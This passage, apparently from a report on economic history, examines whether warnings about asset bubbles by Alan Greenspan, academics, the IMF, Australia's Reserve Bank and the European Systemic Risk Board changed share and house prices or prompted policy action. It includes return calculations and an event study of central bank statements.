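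It is odd that the foreign markets fell further than the one Greenspan was talking about. Traders in Tokyo had only the first reports to go on, while those in New York had a night to read the whole speech. US shares lost about 4 percent over ten days and were setting records again within six weeks, by the account of Dolan (2024), in *Is this Powell's Greenspan exuberance moment?*

### The warning of February 1997 and the March rate rise

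Greenspan returned to his question before a Senate committee on 26 February 1997. In *The Federal Reserve's semiannual monetary policy report* (Greenspan, 1997), he admitted that the Fed had found no satisfying answer, but this time he gave reasons for concern. He said that investors could justify current prices only if they expected profits to grow very fast, and that profit margins were already the highest in a generation. Small changes in those expectations could have "outsized impacts" on share prices. He concluded that "history counsels caution" because past beliefs in a "new era" had often proved to be a mirage.

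He also said that the Fed had no "firm view that equity prices are necessarily excessive", and that it might raise interest rates before inflation appeared. This made the testimony clearer than the speech but harder to study, because any fall in prices might be a response to the argument about profits or to the hint about rates.

The Dow fell more than 100 points, about 1.5 percent, then regained some of the loss as Wall Street analysts told clients that Greenspan had said little new. Lyle Gramley, a former Fed governor, told the Christian Science Monitor in *Fed Chairman Warns Stock Investors Again* that if stocks kept rising, he expected the Fed to raise margin requirements first and then interest rates, perhaps as early as its meeting on 25 March. Margin requirements set the minimum portion of a stock purchase that investors must pay with their own money.

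The Fed raised its main interest rate that day by a quarter of a percentage point, to 5.5 percent. A market strategist quoted in Rynecki (1997) called the increase "a non-event" because Greenspan had already warned twice that higher rates were possible. If investors had expected the increase, some of its effect on prices would have come in February.

Shares fell by about 7 percent. Greenspan wrote in his memoir, quoted in Poor Matthew's Almanac's *we teach what we cannot learn* (2008), that the market then recovered its losses and gained 10 percent more, and that the Dow was close to 7,800 by mid-June. "In effect, investors were teaching the Fed a lesson," he wrote.

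Investors may not have known they were in a contest with the Fed. In a speech on 8 May (Federal Reserve, 1997), Greenspan explained the rate rise as insurance against inflation and compared it to a vaccination. Investors who believed him had no reason to expect another increase just because share prices rose. The Fed did not raise rates again for more than two years, and in the autumn of 1998 it cut them three times after Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed.

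### Did investors react to the valuation or to the prospect of higher rates?

The market reaction to Greenspan's remark in December 1996 fits a fear of higher interest rates better than a new belief that shares were too expensive. Share and bond markets around the world fell together overnight, as the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour's *The Market Shaker* (1996) reported. Higher rates lower the value of existing bonds, which pay a fixed income. If Greenspan had only convinced investors that shares were overpriced, many would have moved their money into government bonds, and bond prices would have risen.

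Some professionals interpreted the speech this way. The economist David Jones told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Greenspan was looking ahead, because if the Dow reached 8,000 by the spring, he would be unable to raise interest rates to fight inflation without crashing the market.

Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, and Brian Sack, a Fed economist, examined how markets reacted to the Fed's policy statements and to Greenspan's testimony and speeches between 1989 and 2003 (Kohn and Sack 2003). The policy statements and testimony had significant effects on interest rates, partly because investors learned something about the economy from them, but remarks that questioned the prices of particular assets typically had no significant effect on those prices. The S&P 500 also barely moved after Jerome Powell said in 2025 that shares were highly valued.

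Greenspan made few such remarks, however, so Kohn and Sack could have missed a small effect. Other news also often made it hard to isolate the effect of his remarks. The Dow fell 2.6 percent on 15 October 1999, the day after Greenspan told bankers to prepare for a sudden loss of confidence in the markets, but the government had also reported an unusually large rise in producer prices that morning.

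If the warnings mattered because they raised the prospect of higher interest rates, they lost force because investors had good reason to expect the Fed to help in a downturn. Traders call this expectation the "Fed put", after a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price however far the market falls. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that low stock returns have predicted easier monetary policy since the mid-1990s, mainly because Fed officials expected households to spend less after share prices fell. Even if officials were not trying to protect shareholders, an investor who noticed the pattern would have feared a crash less.

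### What Fed officials said in private

Greenspan's private view changed during 1996. In May he told the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, that share prices were high, but added, "I am not sure we would know a bubble if we saw it". *Greenspan knew share market boom was a financial "bubble"* (2002), from the socialist news site WSWS, quotes this and later passages from the meeting transcripts.

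On 24 September 1996, Fed governor Lawrence Lindsey argued that a bubble was already forming. Analysts expected profits to grow by more than 11.5 percent a year for the next five years, while the economy was likely to grow by 5.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. If both forecasts came true, profits would grow by almost a third relative to the economy (1.115⁵/1.055⁵ ≈ 1.32). Lindsey thought the Fed should act while the bubble was still "surface froth", because waiting would make the collapse more painful. Central Banking's *Minutes from 1996 Fed meetings bear out* describes him as the strongest supporter of this view inside the Fed.

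Greenspan replied, "I recognize that there is a stock market bubble problem at this point", an exchange that CNNMoney (2002) also reported. His public statements were much weaker: he asked a question in December and denied having a firm view in February. He may have become less sure in the meantime, but investors who would have sold on hearing that the Fed chairman saw a bubble did not learn of this remark until 2002. The episode is therefore a poor test of what a blunt warning would have done.

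Fed officials had reason to be careful about what they said, because their words might move markets too much or not at all. A speaker at one of their closed meetings, quoted by The Washington Times (2007), complained that officials now had only to "whisper or open our mouths or smile" for markets to "go berserk". Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, had warned Greenspan that comments on share prices would probably backfire and damage his credibility, because people would realize that he knew no more than anyone else. Outside economists were also divided. On 3 March 1997, less than a week after Greenspan's testimony, the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of academic and business economists who monitor the Fed, issued a *Policy Statement* (1997) advising the Fed not to meddle with share prices.

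Cecchetti (2003), in *What the FOMC Says and Does When the Stock Market Booms*, found that committee members talked about the stock market more as prices rose, and concluded that they clearly believed shares were overvalued. But *CFO* noted that by the time the Dow had passed 11,200, Greenspan was saying little in public about irrational investors.

#### Margin requirements

The Fed could have raised margin requirements without making borrowing more expensive for firms and home buyers. It had kept them at half the purchase price since 1974. Greenspan told the September 1996 meeting that he could "guarantee" that an increase would get rid of the bubble, whatever it was, but that he was "not sure what else it will do".

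In a commentary dated January 2004, he argued almost the opposite, saying the evidence did not support the idea that higher margin requirements could deflate a bubble. Loans against shares had never exceeded about 1.75 percent of the market's value, and investors could borrow elsewhere or use options, contracts that give similar exposure to share prices for much less money.

Margin lending was low, so a higher margin requirement would not have forced many people to sell. But such loans were also small in Berlin in 1927, and shares crashed there because investors took the cuts in lending as a sign of what the central bank would tolerate. Greenspan may have had a similar reaction in mind in 1996. By 2004 he accepted that share prices might fall if investors took a higher requirement as a sign that interest rates would rise, but he said the expected rate rises would then be the real cause. The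 Fed did not test this by raising the requirement during the boom.

### Greenspan's defence in 2002

By July 2002 US shares had lost more than $7 trillion in value since their peak. In August Greenspan defended the Fed's decision not to attack the boom. He said that raising rates aggressively might have ended it but could have caused a severe recession, which the Los Angeles Times' *Chief Defends Fed Acts Amid Stock Bubble* quotes him calling "the very outcome we would be seeking to avoid". His main evidence was that the Fed had raised its rate by 1.5 percentage points between mid-1999 and May 2000 without cooling share prices. He concluded that only an increase sharp enough to damage the economy could stop a bubble.

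Share prices kept rising for about nine months after the first interest rate increase, much as they had earlier in Tokyo and New York. But by the last increase, in May 2000, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost more than a quarter of its value. Greenspan's evidence shows that higher rates did not work quickly, but it does not rule out that they contributed to the fall.

The economist James Padinha told Fox News that nobody would ever know whether higher rates could have prevented the bubble, but that it was "kind of ridiculous" to say they could have had no effect. Lindsey had argued in 1996 that bursting the bubble early would be painful but far better than waiting. The Fed waited until mid-1999 to begin raising rates, near the end of the boom, so its increases cannot test his argument.

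### The cost of obeying

Greenspan once told Fortune that anyone who left the market when he gave the speech would have missed another 80 percent of gains. Fortune (2025) notes that the figure was closer to 100 percent. That figure counts gains only up to the peak. By 9 October 2002 the S&P 500 had fallen to 777, barely above its close of 744 on the day of the speech.

A fair comparison of the two choices includes dividends for an investor who kept the shares and interest for one who sold and held cash. From the day of the speech to the October low, the index rose from 744 to 777, or 4.4 percent, and reinvested dividends added a further 8.7 percent. Together they turned $100 into about $113 (1.044 × 1.087 ≈ 1.13).

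Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government, are a good stand-in for cash. They returned about 5.3 percent in 1997, 4.9 percent in 1998, 4.7 percent in 1999, 5.9 percent in 2000 and 3.8 percent in 2001. $100 held in bills from the last weeks of 1996 through September 2002 grew to about $129.

| Value of $100 from 5 December 1996 | S&P 500 index | Kept in shares, dividends reinvested | Moved into Treasury bills |
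|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2000 (peak) | 1,527 | $216 | $117 |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 777 | $113 | $129 |
| 31 December 2002 | 880 | $129 | $130 |

An investor who sold shares after Greenspan's remark and held cash had 46 percent less money at the market's peak than one who kept the shares, but 14 percent more at the low. By the end of 2002 the two were level. Shares were ahead of cash almost continuously from the spring of 1997 until July 2002, so the seller looked wrong for more than five years.

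The seller also took much less risk. The shareholder's $216 fell by nearly half in two and a half years, which would have been a serious loss for someone who retired in 2000. But to profit from selling, the investor also had to know when to buy back, and Greenspan's warnings included no price or date for that.

Technology shares followed a similar pattern. According to the R Street Institute's inflation-adjusted figures, the Nasdaq index rose from 1,392 at the time of the speech to 4,106 at the end of 1999. It was back at its 1996 level by September 2001 and 21 percent below it in February 2009. In an interview twenty years after the speech, quoted in Validea's *"Irrational Exuberance" Revisited*, Greenspan gave his forecast a "C" but defended the analysis behind it.

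### The academic warnings of March 2000

Several well-known academics warned about share prices within weeks of the peak. Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in March 2000. On 14 March Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania who generally favoured shares as a long-term investment, called large technology companies a "sucker bet" in the *Wall Street Journal*. On 31 March the *New York Times* published an interview with Franco Modigliani, a Nobel laureate in economics, who said the market was a bubble that would burst.

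The evidence behind these warnings was stronger than in 1996. By Campbell and Shiller's figures, the dividend yield had fallen to a record low of 1.2 percent. Share prices were 44.9 times average earnings over the previous ten years, compared with 28 in 1929. Past patterns in the dividend yield implied that prices would fall by 55 percent after inflation over the next decade. They fell by about 40 percent, so this forecast was much more accurate than the one in 1996.

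The timing of the professors' warnings suggests that they did not burst the bubble. The Dow had peaked on 14 January and the Nasdaq on 10 March, four days before Siegel's article appeared. Modigliani's interview came out a week after the S&P 500 peaked. Shiller's book came out early enough to have influenced the S&P 500 and perhaps the Nasdaq, but he had written most of it in 1999, when he could not have known when prices would start to fall.

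There were also many earlier warnings. Lamont's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* cites a count of almost 6,000 uses of the word "bubble" by journalists in 1999, or about 16 a day. Modigliani had started selling about a year before his interview. With so many warnings, some were bound to fall close to the peak whenever it came, and if shares had peaked in 1999, historians might now credit different professors.

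Most of the people Shiller met on his book tour told him they did not believe him. One portfolio manager agreed with him but said he would ignore the talk because his clients and colleagues would not accept a big change based on one person's opinion. Some hedge funds also held technology shares even though their managers thought them overpriced.

Investors did not rush to sell either. On 1 September 2000, five months after Modigliani's interview, the S&P 500 was still within half a percent of its peak. The Nasdaq had fallen much further, but higher interest rates and growing doubts that many internet companies would ever make a profit could explain that just as well as the professors' warnings. The warnings may have persuaded some people to sell, but the timing gives no good reason to think they caused the crash.

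### Greenspan's later warnings

Greenspan's remarks continued to attract attention after he retired in 2006. On 26 February 2007 he told a business conference in Hong Kong that a US recession was possible by the end of the year. The next day the main Shanghai share index fell 8.8 percent and the S&P 500 fell 3.5 percent.

Many news reports linked his remark to the US fall, but the evidence for a link was much weaker than in December 1996. Greenspan was talking about the US economy, while investors in Shanghai were worried that the Chinese government would crack down on speculation. The fall in China and weak factory orders also put pressure on US shares. Greenspan could no longer raise interest rates, so his remark could not signal what the Fed would do next. The S&P 500 regained its loss within two months.

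In May 2007 Greenspan warned more directly that the rise in Chinese shares was unsustainable and that they could fall dramatically. The Shanghai index slipped by about half a percent the next day. A week later the Chinese government tripled its tax on share trades, and the index fell 6.5 percent in a day. Even so, Chinese shares kept rising until October.

Greenspan's July 2017 warning was about bonds. According to the R Street Institute, he said long-term interest rates were far too low and would rise, which would be bad for asset prices. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was then about 2.3 percent. It rose above 3 percent in 2018 but fell below 1 percent in 2020.

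## House price warnings and what policymakers did with them, 2002–2022

Greenspan maintained that the Fed could stop a share price boom only by raising interest rates far enough to damage the economy. Officials have more options when house prices boom, because most people borrow to buy a home and regulators can restrict that borrowing. Macroprudential rules, which protect the whole financial system, can limit the size of mortgages or make banks hold extra capital. A warning that prompts officials to tighten these rules can be useful even if prices keep rising.

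In the United States, most people who warned about house prices in the early 2000s had no say over mortgage lending. In Australia, the central bank both warned house buyers and raised interest rates. In the European Union, a board that cannot make its own rules has sent formal warnings to individual governments since 2016.

### The American warnings

In 2002 Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, wrote that only a bubble could explain the surge in American house prices. Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010), in *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, describe his evidence. Between 1995 and 2002 house prices had risen almost 30 percent after inflation, while rents had risen only about 10 percent. Similar gaps had opened in the late 1970s and late 1980s, and both times prices later fell relative to rents. More than 9 percent of rental homes stood empty,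 the highest share on record, so rents were unlikely to catch up.

House prices did not peak until 2006, so for four years Baker appeared to be wrong. Gerardi and colleagues think the pessimists lost much of their credibility by warning so early. But by early 2012 average prices had fallen back to roughly their late-2002 level, so people who heeded Baker and rented for ten years missed little lasting gain.

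Karl Case and Robert Shiller gave a more qualified warning in 2003, concluding that some cities showed elements of a bubble. House prices had kept in line with incomes in most states, but in eight, including California and Massachusetts, they had risen more than incomes, employment and interest rates could explain. Case and Shiller also surveyed recent buyers in four areas. More than nine in ten expected prices to rise over the following years, and those around San Francisco expected a rise of 15.7 percent a year for ten years, which would more than quadruple the price of a house. The economist John Quigley suggested that some of these buyers may not have understood compound growth.

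Raghuram Rajan's warning in August 2005 was about banks and investors more than houses. Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was speaking to central bankers at the Fed's yearly conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to a 2011 review of the IMF's record by its Independent Evaluation Office, he argued that financial firms had growing incentives to take risks, which could push asset prices away from fundamental value. If confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full-blown crisis could follow. He thought a crisis was unlikely but would be very costly, and he asked supervisors to be more vigilant. Lending between banks seized up two years later.

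### Why economists disagreed

Gerardi and colleagues reviewed what economists wrote during the boom and sorted them into pessimists, optimists and agnostics. They found that the pessimists were a small minority and that the optimists had serious arguments.

The most widely cited optimistic paper, by Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai, appeared in 2005. It argued that comparing house prices with rents is misleading, because the yearly cost of owning a house depends on much more than its price. They expressed this cost as a share of the price, called the user cost:

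user cost = r + p − t(m + p) + c − g + k

Here r is the interest rate on a safe investment, p is property tax, t is the owner's income tax rate, m is the mortgage rate, c is maintenance, g is the expected yearly rise in the house's value and k is a premium for risk. The term t(m + p) appears because American owners can deduct mortgage interest and property tax from their taxable income. Owning and renting cost the same when the price equals the yearly rent divided by the user cost.

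Suppose a house would rent for $12,000 a year. The risk-free interest rate is 4 percent, the mortgage rate is 6 percent, and property tax is 1.5 percent of the house's value. The owner deducts mortgage interest and property tax from income taxed at 25 percent. Maintenance costs 2.5 percent of the house's value a year, the owner expects the price to rise 3.5 percent a year, and the risk premium for owning is 2 percent. The user cost, or annual cost of owning, is then 4.625 percent of the price, which makes the fair price about $259,000. If both interest rates fall by one percentage point, the fair price rises to about $310,000 with no change in rent. By this reasoning, house prices could rise much faster than rents without a bubble.

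However, the result is just as sensitive to expected price growth. If buyers in the example should have expected 2.5 percent instead of 3.5, the fair price falls to $213,000. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai set expected growth at each city's average over a 25-year period that included the boom. With that assumption, they found that owning a home in 2004 cost no more than usual relative to renting in the vast majority of 46 metropolitan areas.

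Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also saw no bubble in 2004. They argued that the usual price indices partly reflected improvements to houses, and that an index that adjusted for quality had risen much less. They calculated that lower mortgage rates had increased the largest loan a typical household could get by 130 percent between 1990 and 2003.

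The pessimists made mistakes too. In August 2005 Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, argued that bubbles could form only on the coasts, where building was difficult. But prices swung most in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land.

Most economists who studied house prices gave no verdict. Gerardi and colleagues attribute this to the economists' training, which taught them that nobody can reliably predict asset prices, because investors who foresaw a fall would bet on it and bring it about at once. That reasoning is weaker for houses than for shares, because nobody can borrow a house and sell it, and contracts that paid out when risky mortgages failed became widely available only around 2005. The investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini used such contracts in 2006 and made a fortune. They had assumed that house prices must return to their long-run trend,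 and Gerardi and colleagues say that assumption would have earned them a zero in an undergraduate finance exam.

The three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Boston, which had an interest in showing that reasonable people could have missed the crash. They answered critics in the Atlanta Fed's *Answering the Bloggers* (2010). Regulators did not need to know the fair price of a house, which the researchers do show was hard to establish in 2005. Gerardi and other economists had already found in 2008 that investors understood in 2006 how badly subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit histories, would perform if prices fell. Regulators could have asked whether lenders would survive such a fall, even without deciding how likely it was.

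Even people who worked in the mortgage business seem not to have expected a crash. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong traced the home purchases and sales of 400 managers in mortgage securities. If these managers had believed the pessimists, they should have sold or delayed buying in 2004–2006. On average they did neither, and they timed the market no better than lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Some groups bought particularly aggressively. People also choose homes for reasons other than profit, but comparing the managers with other well-paid professionals largely accounts for this.

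### What the Federal Reserve did

Before the housing boom got far, Fed officials had explained why they were reluctant to act on asset prices. In 1999 Greenspan told Congress that calling a bubble meant setting the central bank's judgment against that of millions of investors. Ben Bernanke later argued, as a Fed governor, that even if officials could identify a bubble, interest rates were too blunt a tool to deflate it safely. Kirchner (2009) defends this approach in *Bubble Poppers* and notes that in 2002 the Fed was more worried about falling consumer prices. It had studied Japan in the 1990s and concluded that it should cut rates quickly to keep prices from falling.

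The Fed discussed house prices at its meeting of 29 and 30 June 2005. Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, showed that houses looked about 20 percent overpriced relative to rents. Peach repeated the case against a bubble. Andreas Lehnert, who covered mortgages, saw little danger to lenders. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed proposed three tests for raising interest rates against a bubble: whether officials could identify it, whether its collapse would do serious damage that later rate cuts could not repair, and whether interest rates were the best tool to deflate it.

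Committee members had heard economists argue both sides and had little reason to think that the evidence passed the first test. The third test pointed towards mortgage rules, but the committee that sets interest rates had no authority over them. The Fed's Board of Governors did, and its members sat on the same committee. A 1994 law allowed the Board to ban abusive mortgage lending, but it did not require all lenders to check whether subprime borrowers could repay until July 2008. In December 2005 the Fed and other bank regulators proposed guidance on risky types of mortgage, and they issued the final version in autumn 2006, after prices had peaked.

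The public heard much less about the risk of a housing bubble than the Fed's policy committee did. Greenspan said in May 2005 that there was some froth in local housing markets but no national bubble. The Fed raised its main interest rate from 1 to 5.25 percent between June 2004 and June 2006, but it cited inflation and growth as the reasons. Most American mortgages had fixed rates that depended on long-term interest rates, and the rate on a new 30-year loan rose by less than half a percentage point over the same period.

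Baker (2013) argues that the Fed should have combined words and action. Its economists could have published their evidence on house prices, and Greenspan could have announced that the Fed would bring prices back down. Baker asks how many people would pay $300,000 for a house that the Fed chairman wanted to bring down to $200,000.

This is the signalling channel, and Schacht's success in Berlin suggests that it can work. But an announcement that lowers prices this quickly also leaves recent buyers owing more than their homes are worth. Many recent buyers in 2005 had made small down payments, so an announcement then could have started the wave of defaults it was meant to prevent. The proposal would have been less dangerous in 2002, when Baker gave his first warning, but the evidence was weaker then.

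### The IMF's own warnings

The IMF published Rajan's speech on its website, but according to its Independent Evaluation Office, his analysis influenced neither its research plans nor its main reports. Most staff thought that financial markets were inherently stable and his scenario unlikely. Some said that colleagues objected to the chief economist taking the lead on financial matters. Nobody was clearly responsible for pursuing his concerns.

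The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the dangers, including asset prices above fundamental value and a shift of risk from banks to less regulated firms. But it did not indicate how large the losses might be, and the more prominent *World Economic Outlook* was optimistic. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, both publications said that a slowing housing market would probably have little effect on the financial system. Readers who followed only the headlines concluded that the IMF was mainly worried about trade deficits and inflation.

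The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed IMF economists to find out why the IMF had given few clear warnings before the financial crisis. Some felt unable to challenge American and British officials, who had better data and many more economists. Several senior staff members said strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Officials in some large countries, though not in the United States, pressed the IMF to soften its criticism. The American government refused repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 for a full assessment of its financial system. An assessment might not have helped, since the IMF had assessed Britain's system and found British banks among the strongest in any advanced economy.

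The IMF was blunter with poorer countries. From 2001 it ran a regular exercise to find those most at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, it flagged every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan programme. As early as 2003, some senior staff had proposed including rich countries, but others told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 the IMF applied a new version to rich countries' data from 2006 and flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland. The staff who designed that version already knew where the crisis had struck, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

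The IMF's management accepted the criticism, and IMF (2011) repeats its admission that it had not warned "in a sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way". A clearer warning might still have failed. When the IMF estimated in April 2008 that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.

### Australia, 2002–2004

The Reserve Bank of Australia faced a boom at least as steep as the American one. House prices doubled between 1997 and 2003, rising 18 percent a year in the final two years. Bloxham, Kent and Robson (2010), in *Asset Prices, Credit Growth, Monetary and Other Policies*, trace much of the final surge to people buying homes to let. These investors took out nearly 45 percent of new housing loans by 2003, up from about 25 percent over the previous four years. The government had cut the tax on investment profits in 1999,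 and promoters told seminar audiences they could buy a $400,000 property for as little as $50 a week.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's warnings were unusually specific. It told investors that low rents and a growing number of empty flats made the profits they expected unlikely. In October 2002 Glenn Stevens, the deputy governor, said it was getting "harder and harder to believe" that returns could justify the $4–5 billion that lenders were advancing to investors each month. These statements gave people evidence about value, as the information channel requires. Newspapers reported them widely, and the share of articles on the Reserve Bank and interest rates that also mentioned housing rose from about 10 percent in 2001 to 26 percent in 2003.

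The Reserve Bank of Australia raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in May 2002 and again in June. Lending to investors nevertheless grew by more than 40 percent that year. Ian Macfarlane, the governor, told a parliamentary committee in June 2003 that he had been using "open-mouth policy" but that it might not work as well as other tools.

He also weakened his own message at the same hearing by saying the Bank was considering whether it would need to cut rates. Kirchner argues that this in effect loosened policy, because it led people to expect cheaper borrowing. But the Bank did not cut its rate in 2003, while every other developed economy did.

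Other authorities also acted in 2002 and 2003, though not to a common plan. The banking regulator wrote to the heads of banks about lending standards and tested how their mortgages would perform in a downturn, then made banks hold more capital against riskier loans. The companies regulator took a well-known property promoter, Henry Kaye, to court. The tax office announced more checks on landlords' deductions, and two states tightened the rules for property auctions.

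#### What ended the boom?

The market turned in October 2003, when fewer homes sold at auction, and prices stopped rising in the last two months of the year. The Bank raised rates by another quarter point in November and again in December. The November increase came after the auction market had begun to weaken, so it could have started the turn only if buyers had anticipated it. The banking regulator published the results of its mortgage test on 9 October, two days after the companies regulator had begun new proceedings against Kaye, but the timing does not prove that either event caused the fall in auction sales.

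| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | Up 18 percent a year in 2002 and 2003 | Roughly flat in the large cities for 18 months |
| Western Sydney | Prices rose for longer than in the rest of the city | Down 5 to 20 percent, depending on the suburb |
| Housing credit | Up 21 percent in 2003 | Slowed considerably from 2004 to 2007, especially for investors |
| House price to yearly income | A little over 3 in 2001, 4½ in early 2004 | Slightly lower by 2007 |

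Bloxham and colleagues, who worked for the Reserve Bank, think that many small measures together probably helped to turn the market, but say that no definitive link can be drawn. The economist Adam Posen objected in 2009 that prices recovered after a temporary pause. Bloxham and colleagues reply that investors remained less important afterwards and that buyers had learned that house prices could fall.

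Sceptics doubt that the Bank did anything unusual. Institutional Economics' *The RBA Did Not Prick a Housing Bubble* describes the Bank's policy as textbook inflation targeting accompanied by talk. Macfarlane himself denied in December 2003 that he had raised rates to cool the property market. Bloxham and colleagues estimate that concern about housing left the interest rate at most about a third of a percentage point higher than standard forecasting models implied, a small cost for an investor hoping prices would rise 18 percent a year.

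If the sceptics are right about interest rates, Australia's housing market turned because of the warnings and the regulators' measures, or because prices had risen as far as buyers could afford. American house prices rose for more than two further years without a comparable campaign, which slightly favours the warnings and measures as the explanation. But the two countries differed in many other ways. For example, Australia's export prices began to rise sharply at about the time its house prices levelled off.

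### Formal warnings in the European Union

The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010, after the financial crisis, so that one body would monitor the whole financial system. Its members include the president of the European Central Bank and the governors of the national central banks. It cannot change any country's mortgage rules, but it can issue warnings and recommendations to a named government or authority.

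The Board can issue a warning, which describes a danger and carries no duty to respond, or a recommendation, which proposes a remedy and must include a timetable. Governments and authorities that receive a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". If the Board finds the explanation inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, but it cannot fine anyone. It decides case by case whether to publish its warnings and recommendations.

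The Board has published three rounds of statements about housing. Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein appear because they follow EU financial rules without being members.

| Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom | None |
| September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
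| February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The Board sent each recommendation to a country it had warned in an earlier round. In September 2022 it also published its first warning about the financial system as a whole, prompted by the war in Ukraine and rising energy prices.

#### Which measures did the warnings cause?

Austria is the strongest evidence of the Board's influence. In 2017, a year after the warning, its parliament gave the financial regulator the power to limit mortgages. At first the authorities only issued guidelines, which many banks did not follow. After the Board recommended binding limits, Austria introduced them in August 2022. Buyers generally had to put down at least 10 percent of the price and could spend no more than 40 percent of their income on repayments.

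Luxembourg's government proposed similar powers about a year after receiving its own warning. Parliament passed the law in December 2019, three months after the Board published its recommendation. The limits took effect in January 2021, more than four years after the warning, and house prices rose steeply throughout that period.

Other countries were already doing what the Board wanted. In June 2016, before the Board adopted its warning, Sweden began requiring new borrowers to repay part of their loans each year. The Netherlands was already lowering its mortgage limit by one percentage point of the house price each year, and stopped at 100 percent in 2018 as planned. Britain had restricted very large mortgages in 2014.

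The order of events does not show whether the Board's recommendation changed German policy. Germany's financial regulator announced extra capital requirements for banks on 12 January 2022, six weeks after the Board adopted its recommendation and a month before the Board published it. German officials knew about the recommendation before publication because the German central bank's president sits on the Board. They may have acted because of it, or the Board may have recommended what they already intended. Germany did not introduce the limits on mortgages relative to income that the Board also wanted, which its regulator had no legal power to impose.

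Ireland and Portugal received no warning but also introduced mortgage limits, in 2015 and 2018 respectively. Some of the countries on the Board's list would therefore likely have acted without a warning. The warnings probably mattered most where a central bank wanted new rules and needed help persuading its government.

### What made policymakers respond?

A legal mandate was neither necessary nor sufficient for policymakers to act against a housing boom. Macfarlane said in 2006 that nobody in Australia had a clear mandate to deal with the danger of a boom and bust in asset prices, but the Reserve Bank had already spent two years trying to do so. The Fed had the legal power to regulate mortgage lending throughout the American boom and barely used it, because most of its officials did not expect a crash that would endanger lenders.

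Addressing a warning to a named recipient did not guarantee a response either. The IMF sent yearly assessments to individual governments, but its staff told the largest ones what they wanted to hear. The Board's statements were more critical, and its governors had less to fear from any one government than the IMF's staff did.

Deadlines forced governments to reply, but governments could reply with reasons for doing nothing. The German and Luxembourg cases suggest that having a usable tool mattered more. Regulators could raise banks' capital requirements within weeks if the law already allowed it, while a new limit on borrowers could take years to pass through parliament.

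Officials acted fastest where the person giving the warning also supervised the lenders. Bloxham and colleagues describe an example from Hong Kong, where house prices were rising about 30 percent a year. In May 1991 the Commissioner of Banking urged banks to lend a smaller share of a property's value. Lending had hardly slowed by November, so he asked again, and several large banks cut the most they would lend from 80–90 percent of a property's value to 70 percent. Housing credit then grew much more slowly. After interest rates rose in 1994, house prices fell by 25 percent, but banks' mortgage losses stayed below half a percent of their assets.

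The commissioner did not prevent the fall in prices, but he limited the damage to banks. He had to persuade only a few bankers whom he supervised, whereas Baker had to persuade millions of buyers or a sceptical Fed. Sweden's central bank tried the Australian approach from 2005 to 2007, raising its rate by two percentage points and repeatedly criticizing the growth of house prices and debt. A 2006 report for the Swedish parliament called it a mistake to look beyond inflation. Later research credited the bank with moderating the boom, but in 2016 Sweden was among the first countries that the European Systemic Risk Board warned about housing risks.

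## Market reactions to more than 1,000 central bank statements

Market noise can hide a warning's effect in a single episode, so Born and colleagues pooled 367 financial stability reports with 768 speeches and interviews by central bank governors. The reports are central banks' regular assessments of risks to the financial system, and the speeches and interviews discuss the same subject. The data cover 37 central banks from 1996 to September 2009. The Fed published no stability reports in those years, so its only statements in the data are its chairmen's speeches and interviews.

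### Scoring the tone of a statement

The researchers had too many texts to grade by hand, so they used a program called Diction. It measures how often a text uses words it lists as optimistic, then subtracts the score for words it lists as pessimistic. They ran it on the overview of each report and, for speeches, on the first newswire story about the governor's remarks. They then ranked the scores and divided them into thirds, labelled optimistic, neutral and pessimistic.

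Greenspan's remark in March 2004 that American banks were healthy counted as optimistic. On 24 September 2008, nine days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Stefan Ingves, the governor of Sweden's central bank, said that the financial system was stable, and this also counted as optimistic. Christian Noyer, governor of the Bank of France, said in February 2008 that the global financial system had been in crisis for over a year, which counted as pessimistic.

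For each statement, Born and colleagues calculated the abnormal return on the country's financial shares over periods of up to 60 trading days. To average optimistic and pessimistic statements together, they reversed the sign of the returns after pessimistic ones, so a positive average means that prices moved in the direction of the statement's tone.

### Reports mattered in calm times and speeches in the crisis

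After financial stability reports, prices moved in the direction of their tone by an average of 0.27 percent on the day of publication, 1.27 percent after 25 trading days and 1.6 percent after 50. These effects are large for documents that most central banks publish twice a year, but they were unreliable. After 25 days, prices had moved in the expected direction in 57 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

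The results changed with the financial crisis, which the researchers date from the run on the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007. Before then, reports moved prices by 2.1 percent over 25 days, and speeches had no statistically significant effect. During the crisis, reports had no systematic effect, and speeches moved prices by 1.87 percent.

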